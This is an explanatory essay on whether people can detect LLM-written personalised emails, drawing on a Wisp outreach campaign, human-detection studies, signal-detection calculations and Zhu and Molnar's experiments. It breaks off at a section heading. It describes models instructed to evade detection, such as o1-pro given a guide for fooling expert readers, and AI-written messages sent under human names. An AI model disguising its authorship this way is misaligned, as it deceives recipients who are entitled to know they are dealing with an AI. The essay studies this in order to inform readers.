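# Whether recipients can detect personalised messages written by language models, and why reply rates are a biased test

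## What it means for a recipient to detect AI writing

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write new text on request. Companies and individuals now use them to write personalised messages, which are written to one person and use facts about that person. These messages usually go out under a human name. Some recipients reply, often warmly, and the sender concludes that nobody could tell an LLM wrote the message. To judge that conclusion, we need to know how often recipients notice and how many of those who notice tell the sender.

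Raymond Yeh, whose company sells software for managing blogs, wrote that no recipient of his outreach emails "seemed to detect" the AI, and later in the same article that not one person detected it. Wisp's *How I Use AI Agents to Send 1000 Personalized Email for Outreach*, which he published on 31 May 2024, describes sending around 970 emails in a day to developers with public blogs. More than 180 people clicked through to his product, and more than ten signed up. Many wrote back to thank him for such a thoughtful message, a few of them in Chinese or Korean, because he had set up the AI to write to people in their own language. Yeh admitted to "a tinge of guilt".

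In a campaign like this, one program collects what the recipient has published, an LLM uses some of it to write an email that mentions the recipient's work, and other software sends the email and keeps a record. At Wisp, this took a median of 26 seconds and cost about 20 cents per email. When Yeh wrote the emails himself a few days earlier, each one took him 15 to 20 minutes.

Vendors argue the same way. AiSDR (2025), a company whose AI writes sales emails for its clients, has a "wall of love" on its website where it shows some of those emails next to replies it has chosen.

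About a month after Yeh's account, the daily digest *Today in HN* (Morning, Hackers, 2024) listed a post called "I Received an AI Email" among the day's top stories on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post's writer had received an email from a Raymond who recommended Wisp, had found out that an AI agent wrote it, and thought it impersonal and spammy. This email may have been from the batch of 970 or from a later one. If it was from the batch of 970, at least one of those recipients found out at some point that AI had written the message.

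Soares's *AI Sales Email Personalization* describes a Hacker News discussion of automated sales email, probably the one about this post, though Soares does not link to it. One commenter mocked the sender for reasoning that because people would hate an automated email, he should send them one designed to deceive them. Others raised survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible. The sender sees the people who reply but not those who recognised the template and deleted the email. In Soares's retelling, these silent people are the majority, which nobody in the discussion could have known. The objection holds even if they are a minority, as long as the sender cannot tell how many there are.

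### What the recipient may be doubting

Detection here means that the recipient correctly comes to believe that an LLM wrote the message. A recipient who finds an email suspicious may instead doubt that the person who signed it exists, or think that the sender wants to rob them. These suspicions often occur together, and one can be right while the others are wrong.

A real sender with honest intentions can still send AI writing. *Friends and AI* recounts how the designer Neven Mrgan got an email from a friend who asked him a question over several paragraphs, then mentioned having used AI to write them. Telling the recipient this is disclosure, and it leaves nothing to detect. Mrgan had no reason to doubt who his friend was or what the friend wanted, but he compared the email to a birthday card with only the printed greeting inside. FlowingData (2024) quotes him as not wanting friendships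 "outsourced to server farms". Strangers who send AI writing can also be real people. AInauten's *Ask HN* summarises a complaint from somebody who gets LLM-written sales emails every day from people with genuine LinkedIn profiles, all following the same pattern of compliment, pitch and request. The natural check is to look up the sender, and all of those emails would have passed it.

A message from an invented sender may still have been written by a person. The American flour company Washburn-Crosby made up Betty Crocker in 1921 to give its staff a name to sign when they answered customers' questions about baking. Craig Bailey, who co-hosts a marketing podcast, describes a sales email made to look like a note that a chief executive had passed to an assistant, who then forwarded it to Bailey. No such exchange had taken place. Bailey and his co-host had already discussed the trick in August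 2018, years before anyone could buy an LLM tool for writing sales email.

Krebs on Security (2021), the reporter Brian Krebs's site, covered an FBI warning about criminals who pose as recruiters to get personal data or money from job seekers. The previous year, 16,012 people had reported employment scams to the FBI's complaint centre. The article appeared a year and a half before ChatGPT, so people must have written nearly all of those messages. A job seeker who deleted one because it seemed AI-written would have made the right decision despite being wrong about the author.

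The distinction matters when someone infers what recipients believe from what they do. In the forum thread *Anyone Getting "Realistic" Fake Emails?* a recipient phoned the company that an email claimed to come from and learned that nobody there had heard of the sender. The call settled whether to trust the email, but not who or what had written it. Similarly, some of the developers who replied to Wisp asked how Yeh had found their address, and he took this as compatible with nobody questioning the emails. They may simply have been curious, or they may have begun to wonder about the sender and been too polite to say so.

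Authorship comes in degrees as well. *Friends and AI* distinguishes an email whose grammar an AI has checked from one whose message an AI has written, and most people would probably accept that distinction. Yeh's emails are harder to classify, because he wrote a 700-word brief on tone and structure, with examples, that shaped all of them. The workable test is who chose the wording. By that test, an LLM wrote Yeh's emails, and a person who runs a spelling check over a letter is still its author. The test gives no clear answer for a draft that a person and an LLM have passed back and forth five times, so a recipient who calls it "AI" is neither clearly right nor wrong.

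### From delivery to a visible reaction

A sender sees a sign of suspicion only if the mail system delivers the message and the recipient opens it, reads at least some of it, suspects an LLM, acts on the suspicion, and voices it. People drop out at each stage.

Some recipients had no chance to notice AI writing because the Wisp emails sent to them bounced or landed in spam folders. Yeh's click rate of 20 per cent (180 out of 970 is nearer 19) counts these emails in the total. The reply rate, the share of delivered messages that receive a reply, is more commonly used, but nobody outside the company can calculate it for this campaign because Yeh gives neither the number delivered nor the number of replies. Yeh's "not a single recipient" claim could therefore be based on thirty people or on a hundred.

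Opening a message and reading it are separate stages because the recipient can become suspicious between them. The startup investor Paul Graham, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that many founders now send him emails in a punchy journalistic style that no founder used before. He takes them for AI writing and says he has never "knowingly finished reading" one. This is unprompted suspicion, in which a recipient thinks AI may have written a message although nobody has raised the question. Graham stops reading and the founder gets no reply, which also happens when an investor is busy or bored.

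Other people suspect AI only later, or because of something outside the text. The blogger Peter Rukavina got an email from a reader who claimed to have spent a week in his archives and who summed up his outlook well. It warmed his heart, but he then did some basic research and found that a bot had sent it. A researcher would have recorded him as convinced if they had asked right after he read the email, but as having detected the bot if they had asked at the end of the weekend.

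People also differ in how they act on a suspicion. They can delete the message, ignore it, look up the sender, or answer anyway. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Julien Danjou describes replying to a cold email from "Elif", learning that Elif was an AI agent, and continuing the conversation because it interested him. A man named Lee had set the agent to sell a product he had built. The exchange with Danjou was long, but by Danjou's account the agent won no customers.

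Recipients voice suspicion only at the last stage, either to the sender or in public. Senders who judge by their own inboxes may never see the public statements. In *Laying it on thick*, a post on his blog, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) complained about a sharp rise in emails that tie some stranger's project to obscure parts of his own work. He called them "fundamentally dishonest" and guessed that they came from a single prompt telling an AI to find 500 people and write to each. The artist David Revoy likewise showed his followers a suspicious email and asked what they thought, adding that he could not verify his guess. One follower answered that it looked much like ordinary spam and that a person had probably written it.

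Each of the common measures observes one of these stages, usually a late one. A click shows that a recipient opened the message and followed a link. It happens before any conversation and contains no words, so it can't express any suspicion the recipient has. A reply shows that the recipient decided to respond, and it can express a suspicion if they choose to include it. But a table of reply rates would still have counted Danjou's second message to Elif as a success like any other.

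Complaints come from the voicing stage, which few people reach. Krebs on Security notes the Justice Department's frequent reminder that relatively few victims of employment scams report them to the FBI's centre. Someone who has lost ten seconds to a flattering email has much less reason to complain than those victims, who have lost money or handed over their identity papers. Some complaints about AI also don't involve detection. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious about a thank-you email, but he had nothing to detect because it was credited to Claude Opus 4.5 and carried a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. By contrast, the philosopher Henry Shevlin got an email that, according to Fast Company, identified its author in the second paragraph as a large language model, and he was struck by how well it engaged with his recent paper.

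Survey answers are the only one of these measures that can capture suspicion itself, including the suspicion of people who did nothing about it. To include those people, a researcher has to question a follow-up sample, which is a random selection of recipients that includes people who never replied. Asking them whether AI wrote a text measures prompted detection, because the question itself suggests the idea. Someone who answers "yes, probably AI" may not have thought of it when they first read the email.

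### Counting right and wrong guesses

An experiment usually divides people or messages at random into groups, called arms. One arm might get emails from an LLM and another emails from a human writer. Because chance decided who got which, a large enough difference between the arms can be attributed to the emails. Wisp sent every recipient an AI-written email instead of dividing them into arms, so we can't tell how many would have clicked on one that Yeh had typed himself. He had written a few by hand days before, but he reports no results for them.

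Two rates measure how well people detect AI text. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that they judge to be AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that they wrongly judge to be AI. Both are needed, because a reader who calls everything AI has a perfect hit rate and the worst possible false-alarm rate. The blogger behind BikeGremlin recalls a false alarm in which a stranger accused a reply of "being AI", though he and a colleague had written it entirely by hand. He also suspected that an AI had written a fan email he received, but he was not certain. That judgement may be a hit or another false alarm, and he has no way to find out.

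How far to trust an accusation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages in a given setting that are AI-written. A hypothetical reader might flag 70 of every 100 AI emails and 20 of every 100 human ones. If 10 emails in 100 come from an LLM, the reader correctly flags 7 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 human ones, so most of the accusations are wrong. If 80 in 100 come from an LLM, the same reader makes 56 correct accusations and 4 wrong ones. Graham's confidence about founders' emails may be well placed if most founders now write with AI. But he cannot work out his own hit rate, because he can't count the AI emails he read to the end without noticing. A recipient seldom knows who wrote each text, but an experimenter who picks the texts does, and can ask readers which ones they think are AI-written.

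## How well people tell AI text from human text when asked

The best-known tests of this kind date from just before ChatGPT. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments, with 4,600 participants in total, that asked people which short self-descriptions an AI had generated. The descriptions were like those that freelancers, Airbnb hosts and users of dating sites write. Half came from real profiles, and half from language models that the researchers had trained further on thousands of profiles from the same sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. Offering some of them a bonus for a good score did not help, nor did telling others after each answer whether they were right.

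The participants agreed with one another a little more often than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some ideas about what AI writing looks like, but most of those ideas were wrong. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although a separate group of readers found such mistakes in 19.6 per cent of the human profiles and only 14.8 per cent of the generated ones. They also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but these too were more typical of the human profiles. Mentions of family and the use of "I" made a profile seem human, but neither was clearly linked to whether a person had written it.

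Two of their cues worked, because repetition and nonsense were both more common in the generated profiles. A simple rule based on the separate group's marks for those two faults identified a profile's source with 58.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 per cent for the people who judged directly whether AI had written it. The text therefore contained some evidence, but readers made poor use of it because they also relied on cues that were misleading or uninformative.

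A sender could exploit the features that readers associate with human writing. Jakesch and colleagues generated many profiles with a language model and kept the ones that had these features. New participants judged 65.7 per cent of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written.

These experiments used GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3, which are now several generations old. The finding that ordinary readers do little better than chance has held up since.

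### Thirty newer studies

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The texts included restaurant reviews, social media posts, Hungarian stories, radiology reports, exam questions, student essays and personal statements for applications. The groups of readers ranged from two expert poets to 600 paid online workers. In 17 of the studies, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance, and in six they concluded that people did. Accuracy ranged from 28 per cent, for 20 language instructors trying to identify machine translations, to 100 per cent, for the two poets.

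Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at telling AI text from human text. That is probably right about the average reader, but the review is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of its 24 accuracy figures for text are clearly above 50 per cent, meaning that the whole margin of error is above 50 per cent. Ramos calculated these margins from the number of readers in each study, regardless of how many texts each reader judged. In one study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. By Ramos's method, even a perfect score from two raters has a margin of error that reaches down to about 34 per cent, so this study could not count as clearly above chance however accurate its raters were.

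The review also does not list which models wrote the texts, so it can't show whether newer models are harder to spot. Recent studies don't always test recent models. *Interrupting the Chain*, an August 2026 study of AI-generated disinformation, gives results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Larger studies have found the same for ordinary readers. Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell which ones a machine had written. This held for all six models, including small ones that anybody can download and run.

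### Readers who are rarely wrong

A group that averages close to 50 per cent could still include a few people who are excellent. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) looked for such people. The study paired 150 non-fiction articles from American publications with counterparts that LLMs wrote from each article's title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelancers read batches of 60 articles, half of them AI-written. For each article they gave a verdict, a confidence score and a paragraph of reasons, and nobody told them which ones they had got wrong.

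Four of the first readers either did not use LLMs or did not use them for writing. They flagged 56.7 per cent of the AI articles and 51.7 per cent of the human ones as AI-written, which is hardly better than chance, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people like that. On the same batch, the five experts flagged an average of 92.7 per cent of the AI articles and about 4 per cent of the human ones. Over all five batches, their majority vote correctly classified 299 of the 300 articles.

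The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, citing words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36 per cent, for instance always listing three things. They also noticed grammar that was too correct, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which all the supposed experts spoke the same way. One of the experts paid attention to names, which were a useful clue because nearly two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o included somebody called Emily or Sarah.

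The other readers looked at some of the same features but misread them. The experts knew which particular words to look for, whereas these readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more correctly than AI does, the same mistake Jakesch and colleagues' participants made.

Experience with LLMs does not make everyone an expert, however. To find the extra four, Russell and colleagues tested ten freelancers who had edited LLM text and used LLMs often. Each got five articles that most of the first readers had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those five then scored at least 90 per cent on the full batch. The researchers say they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, and 299 out of 300 is best read as an estimate of that limit.

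The majority vote also obscures a sharp drop in one expert's detection rate. This expert caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. In the fourth, where OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles, the expert caught 5 out of 30. In the fifth, where the researchers had told o1-pro how to avoid sounding like AI, the expert caught none. The expert had taken contractions and slang as evidence of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both.

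### Why the results differ

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes the existing studies as "incomparable in almost every aspect". That is true of the two studies above, which differ in their readers, texts, models and instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each difference explains.

The effect of readers' experience has the best evidence behind it, because Russell and colleagues had experts and non-experts read the same 60 articles. The kind of experience seems to matter, and having corrected a lot of LLM prose may be more useful than knowing about LLMs. One of the non-experts used LLMs daily, though not for writing. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people's general AI literacy did not predict how well they could spot AI in a group chat.

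Length probably matters as well. The Airbnb profiles in the older experiments had 30 to 60 words and the freelancers' profiles 60 to 90, and participants typically spent 14 seconds on each. Russell and colleagues' articles averaged between about 625 and 815 words, and readers spent five minutes or more on each, including time to write down their reasons. A patient reader has more chances to notice an LLM's habits when they recur over a long text. But length isn't enough by itself, since in one study from Ramos's review, 20 surgeons judged full manuscripts of around 2,500 words and were right 54 per cent of the time.

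The comparison doesn't show that newer models are harder to detect. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned from thousands of real profiles to write similar ones. The models in the later study wrote articles in their default style, which people who edit LLM text see every day. An old model that copies its genre closely may therefore be harder to detect than a much better one writing in its default style. Detection also depends on the content of the text. In *Interrupting the Chain*, readers recognised the origin of 58.6 per cent of AI-written fake news but only 44.6 per cent of true AI-written news.

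Instructions can change a model's default style. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a series of Turing tests, in which a person chats with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and the results depended strongly on how such instructions were worded. A sender can give a model similar instructions, as Yeh did in the 700-word brief he wrote for his outreach emails.

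Experts seem harder to fool with such methods. Before their last batch, Russell and colleagues paid their readers to list the clues they relied on, turned the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. Four of the five readers still caught at least 86 per cent of these articles. One of the four became so wary that they also flagged 23 per cent of the human articles, up from 7 per cent or less in earlier batches. Attempts to disguise AI text can therefore lead readers to mistake more human writing for AI, even when the disguise fails.

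Human editing is the factor with the least evidence. Russell and colleagues used unedited AI articles, whereas many people who send AI-written messages presumably change a few words first. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned some of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges asked which text in a pair was human-written picked the warned writer's 54 per cent of the time, although both writers had used the chatbot. Both groups edited very little, which may be the more telling result. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of one of the chatbot's answers, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and somebody writing to an important client might take more care, but the experiment does not show how thorough editing would affect detection.

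### From a hit rate to an accusation

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 students a GPT-4-generated dialogue about exercise and mental health, and 61.6 per cent correctly answered that AI was involved. They used no human-written dialogues, so they could not measure how often students would mistake human text for AI text.

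In a 2025 study that Ramos includes, Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 university lecturers to judge whether excerpts of academic writing were written by AI or by a human. The lecturers recognised 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones, wrongly flagging the other 36 per cent as AI. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), which summarises the same study, professional-quality AI text was especially hard to classify.

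Signal detection theory offers a way to turn two such rates into one measure of skill. Suppose that every text gives the reader an impression of how AI-like it is, and that this impression can be placed on a scale. AI texts score higher on average, but both kinds vary, so the scores form two overlapping bell curves. The reader picks a threshold and calls everything above it AI. The hit rate is then the share of the AI curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the human curve above it. The reader's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely a bell curve spreads):

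d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, larger shares become positive, and smaller ones become negative. For the lecturers, z(0.57) is about 0.18 and z(0.36) is about −0.36, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.53. A reader who can't tell the texts apart has a d′ of 0 because the two curves coincide.

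The measure d′ separates skill from suspiciousness. A lecturer with the same d′ who was suspicious enough to flag half of all human texts as AI would catch 70 per cent of the AI texts instead of 57, but would be no better at telling the two apart.

How often an accusation is right also depends on the base rate. If this lecturer had an inbox of 1,000 messages, 200 of them AI-written, and performed as well on messages as on academic prose, the lecturer would flag 114 of the AI messages and 288 of the 800 human ones. Of those 402 accusations, 114, or about 28 per cent, would be right, compared with 20 per cent if the lecturer accused people at random.

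If the lecturer raised the threshold until only 1 in 100 human messages was flagged, slightly over half of the accusations would still be wrong, and the lecturer would now miss more than 96 per cent of the AI messages.

The next table gives the same calculation for other readers. It includes *DEDICAITE*, another study of academics, who correctly identified 58 per cent of ChatGPT's texts and 72 per cent of students' texts.

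| Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accusations that are right if 20% of messages are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat participants (Yan and colleagues) | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 22% |
| Non-experts (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 | 22% |
| Lecturers (Fiedler and Döpke, in Ramos) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 28% |
| Academics (*DEDICAITE*) | 58% | 28% | 0.78 | 34% |
| Experts (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 85% |

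Three of these groups have nearly the same hit rate, but their d′ ranges from 0.13 to 0.78 because they differ in how often they flag human writing. The figures are rough because calculating them meant treating each group as one reader and assuming that the test texts resemble an inbox. Still, they show why an accusation from an unknown reader is weak evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* leaves open whether Amazon book reviewers who accuse authors of using AI are right.

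The false-alarm rate matters to senders too. If 57 per cent of recipients say, when asked, that an email looks AI-written, the lecturers' results suggest that 36 per cent would have said the same about an email typed by a person, so only the remaining 21 percentage points reflect a difference between the two kinds of text.

### What a personal message changes

A message to one person is usually much shorter than a magazine article, which should make detection harder, but the recipient knows the subject. In *DEDICAITE*, only 11 per cent of participants got a text on a topic they were familiar with, whereas a blogger who receives praise for a blog post knows exactly what the post said. If an LLM gets the post wrong, the blogger may notice even when outside judges don't. None of the tests of articles and profiles gave readers this advantage.

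Knowing the sender may also help a recipient recognise an imitation. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to make an LLM answer questions as the volunteer would. Judges then ranked several imitations together with the volunteer's real answer. Five strangers, given only a short profile of the volunteer, found one of the imitations more plausible than the real answers. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than any imitation. With one volunteer, a handful of judges and a small model, this is only a hint, but it makes sense because friends can judge whether an answer sounds like the volunteer, while strangers can only judge whether it sounds like a person.

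Even friends can find it difficult to tell a person from an LLM imitating him. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 friends of the study's lead author chat for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners, the author and an LLM system that imitated him using his old messages. Thirteen of the 20 correctly identified the author, which could easily be luck with so few games. The researchers had let the friends believe that only people were playing. When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six said they had suspected it, but the researchers note that they had no comparable figure for games without an AI.

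Some of the friends' reasons depended on earlier conversations. One noticed that the imitation said "let's gooooo" near the start of the chat, whereas the real man tends to say it at the end. Another called his chat partner incompetent and got no reaction, although his friend would have pushed back. In a similar experiment, IMPersona, LLMs imitated people to their acquaintances. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the best predictors of detection in that experiment were how often the two people texted each other and how much the judge had used AI.

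The recipient of a cold email has no earlier messages from the sender to compare it with. Yan and colleagues' chat study comes closer to that situation, although people in a live chat can also respond and ask questions. They put 786 people into ten-minute group chats with strangers, some of whom were AI agents with ordinary names. They asked participants only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. Participants judged 31.7 per cent of the AI teammates to be AI, and wrongly judged 27.6 per cent of the human teammates to be AI. Yet in groups with one AI and two people, a statistical model identified the AI 95 per cent of the time from features of its messages. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied fast or sounded scripted, although people can do both.

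All of these researchers asked about AI at some point, but the timing of the question may matter a great deal. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, knowing that they had to decide which it was. They were right in 60 per cent of the games against a bot, nearly twice the hit rate in the group chats. The two studies differ in other ways, but Ramos's review includes a small experiment that tested the effect of a warning directly. Women who were told beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the warning. People who open an email get no warning, so they can suspect AI only if the possibility occurs to them.

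## Whether recipients suspect AI when nobody raises it

The share of recipients who wonder about AI limits the share who can detect it. If 5 in 100 recipients wonder whether AI wrote an email, and 60 per cent of those 5 correctly decide that it did, only 3 in 100 detect the AI, even if all 100 would have scored 60 per cent in a test. In practice, the people who wonder have probably noticed something odd or know LLM prose well, so they may be right more often than the others would be.

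Research on lying suggests that few recipients will wonder whether AI wrote a message. IAI's *When to believe lies* reports that people in lie-detection experiments are right 54 per cent of the time on average, and that they believe more often than they doubt even when the experimenter has warned them about lies. Truth-default theory holds that outside such experiments, people rarely consider whether a statement is false unless something prompts them. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess truthfulness spontaneously. An AI-written email need not contain a lie, but recipients may take its authorship for granted in the same way.

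### The same email with four explanations

Jiaqi Zhu of Duke University and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan tested whether recipients suspect AI when nobody raises it, in two online experiments with more than 1,300 US adults. They posted the first as a preprint in 2025 and published both in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to the University of Michigan's news release, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2026), people do not naturally suspect AI use.

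The first experiment, from November 2024, had 647 participants. Zhu and Molnar presented it as a survey about social perceptions and did not mention AI when recruiting. Each participant imagined getting an email from someone called Alex, who was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be their nanny, a stranger applying for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long.

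After reading the email, one group was told that Alex had written every word without a chatbot. Another was told that a chatbot had written all of it and Alex had changed nothing. A third was asked to imagine being unsure which was true. All three groups first read a short description of AI chatbots. The fourth group got no information about AI and went straight to the questions, which is closest to how people normally read email.

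All participants wrote down a first impression of Alex and then rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the average for each situation, and combined them into one score.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
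| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who knew about the chatbot thought much less of Alex than those who knew that Alex had written every word of the email. The gap was 1.69 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The uninformed group differed from those who knew Alex had written it by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

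Most uninformed participants had probably not thought of AI, which helps to explain this result. The uncertain group, who were told that AI was a possibility, scored Alex half a standard deviation lower than the uninformed group did. Mentioning the possibility should have made little difference if uninformed participants had already been considering it. Part of the drop may have occurred because the description of chatbots also hinted at what the researchers wanted to know.

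*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes the second experiment, which Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later to see whether people had become more suspicious. The 654 new participants read a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. They also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. The results were the same as before. Uninformed participants credited the sender with as much mental effort as participants who knew a person had written the text did. Participants who knew the sender had used AI thought less of the sender, and their lower estimates of effort and accuracy fully explained this.

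Zhu and Molnar had expected frequent AI users to be more suspicious. Molnar, in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, reports that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew about the AI. When they had no information, they formed much the same impressions as everyone else. This is compatible with the near-perfect scores of Russell and colleagues' experts, who edited LLM prose for a living and knew they were looking for it. A few such experts among several hundred participants would hardly change the average.

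### From an impression to a belief

Zhu and Molnar also used the ratings to estimate how likely participants in the uncertain group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. Their model treats an impression formed under uncertainty as a mixture of the two impressions that people form when they are certain, weighted by probability:

I(uncertain) = p × I(AI) + (1 − p) × I(human)

Here I is the average impression and p is the probability that the reader gives to AI. Solving for p gives:

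p = (I(human) − I(uncertain)) / (I(human) − I(AI))

The figures in the table give p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) = 0.26 / 1.33, or just under 20 per cent. Zhu and Molnar report 19.4 per cent, and 13.6 per cent when they use the tone of the written first impressions instead of the ratings. So participants judged Alex as if a chatbot probably hadn't written the email, even though they had just read that one might have.

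For the uninformed group, the same formula gives (0.39 − 0.43) / 1.33, or about −3 per cent. A probability can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. The margin of error around the difference between the two groups allows a true numerator as high as 0.08, which would make p about 6 per cent.

An average belief of 6 per cent could mean that everybody was very slightly doubtful, or that 6 people in 100 were certain and the rest had no doubts. With roughly 160 people in each group, about ten uninformed participants could have been sure that a chatbot wrote the email without the averages looking much different. At that rate, 60 readers in a campaign that reached 1,000 would have noticed. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that few people suspected AI than that nobody did. Counting how many uninformed participants mentioned AI in their written first impressions would be a more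 direct test, which anyone could run on Zhu and Molnar's public data.

The model also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend of using AI seems worse than being fooled. Under the model, a reader who thought AI and human authorship equally likely would score Alex at about −0.28. If the uncertain group did think so but were lenient, they could still have arrived at 0.13, and the 19.4 per cent would then reflect their leniency as well as their beliefs.

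Another complication is that people suspect different amounts of AI use. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the author of a text before and after learning what percentage of it AI had written or edited. The higher the percentage, the more the ratings fell. A reader who is certain that Alex used AI for a quarter of an email might therefore give the same rating as one who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that AI wrote all of it, and the formula can't distinguish between these two cases.

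Nakano and colleagues' study also shows how readily people find evidence for an explanation once they have one. After the disclosure, participants commonly complained that the writing felt mechanical or unnatural, although the researchers had highlighted the supposed AI sentences at random and GPT-4o had generated the entire text.

### When knowing about AI lowers an impression

The formula works only if people think less of a sender who uses AI, which they do for most personal messages. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found this penalty both when AI had written the whole message and when it had only helped. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, by Collins, describes six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK, who judged AI use most harshly in love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Nakano and colleagues' participants also marked authors down most for using AI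 in social writing, such as letters of thanks. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly contributed a tenth of it.

The penalty depends on the kind of message, though. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) had participants imagine getting a message from a character who thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them for something. Some messages carried a label saying that AI had helped write parts of them. The label made characters who gave thanks or apologised seem less warm, but not those who bragged or blamed.

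Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that the label weakens the message as evidence about the sender. If AI helped write them, an apology is weaker evidence of kindness and an accusation is weaker evidence of coldness. For a boastful message, I(human) and I(AI) may then be almost equal, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Even if readers were sure that AI wrote the message, their ratings would not show it.

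Zhu and Molnar's emails all presented Alex in a good light, and the penalty for using AI was large enough for suspicion to show up in the ratings. A sales email usually combines a compliment with boasting about a product, so the penalty may be smaller and ratings a weaker test of suspicion. An experiment on real recipients could measure the penalty by telling one group that AI wrote the emails.

### Nearly half of people do it themselves

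In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, 46 per cent of participants said that they had used a chatbot in the past two weeks to write or edit a message. On average, they guessed that 42 per cent of Americans had ever done this, and that only 34 per cent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had. Yet the uninformed group judged Alex as if Alex could not have used AI.

The 46 per cent is not directly comparable with the 19.4 per cent that the formula gives for the uncertain group, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability for one email. Across the whole sample, participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16 per cent of days. They presumably wrote other messages without it on those days, and the figure counts light editing as use. A 19.4 per cent chance that a chatbot wrote an entire email may therefore be about right,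 or even too high for an ordinary message, although a chatbot is more likely to have written a polished cover letter than most other messages. The uninformed group's near-zero estimate is harder to defend.

Zhu and Molnar suggest several reasons for it. Few people have received a convincing message and later found out that AI wrote it. People may also prefer to believe that those close to them write their own messages, which would explain why participants guessed a lower figure for friends and relatives than for the country.

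Some senders make the opposite mistake. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that workers assume their clients can recognise AI use, so they don't actively disclose it, even when the clients would like to know.

### Whether the result applies to cold emails

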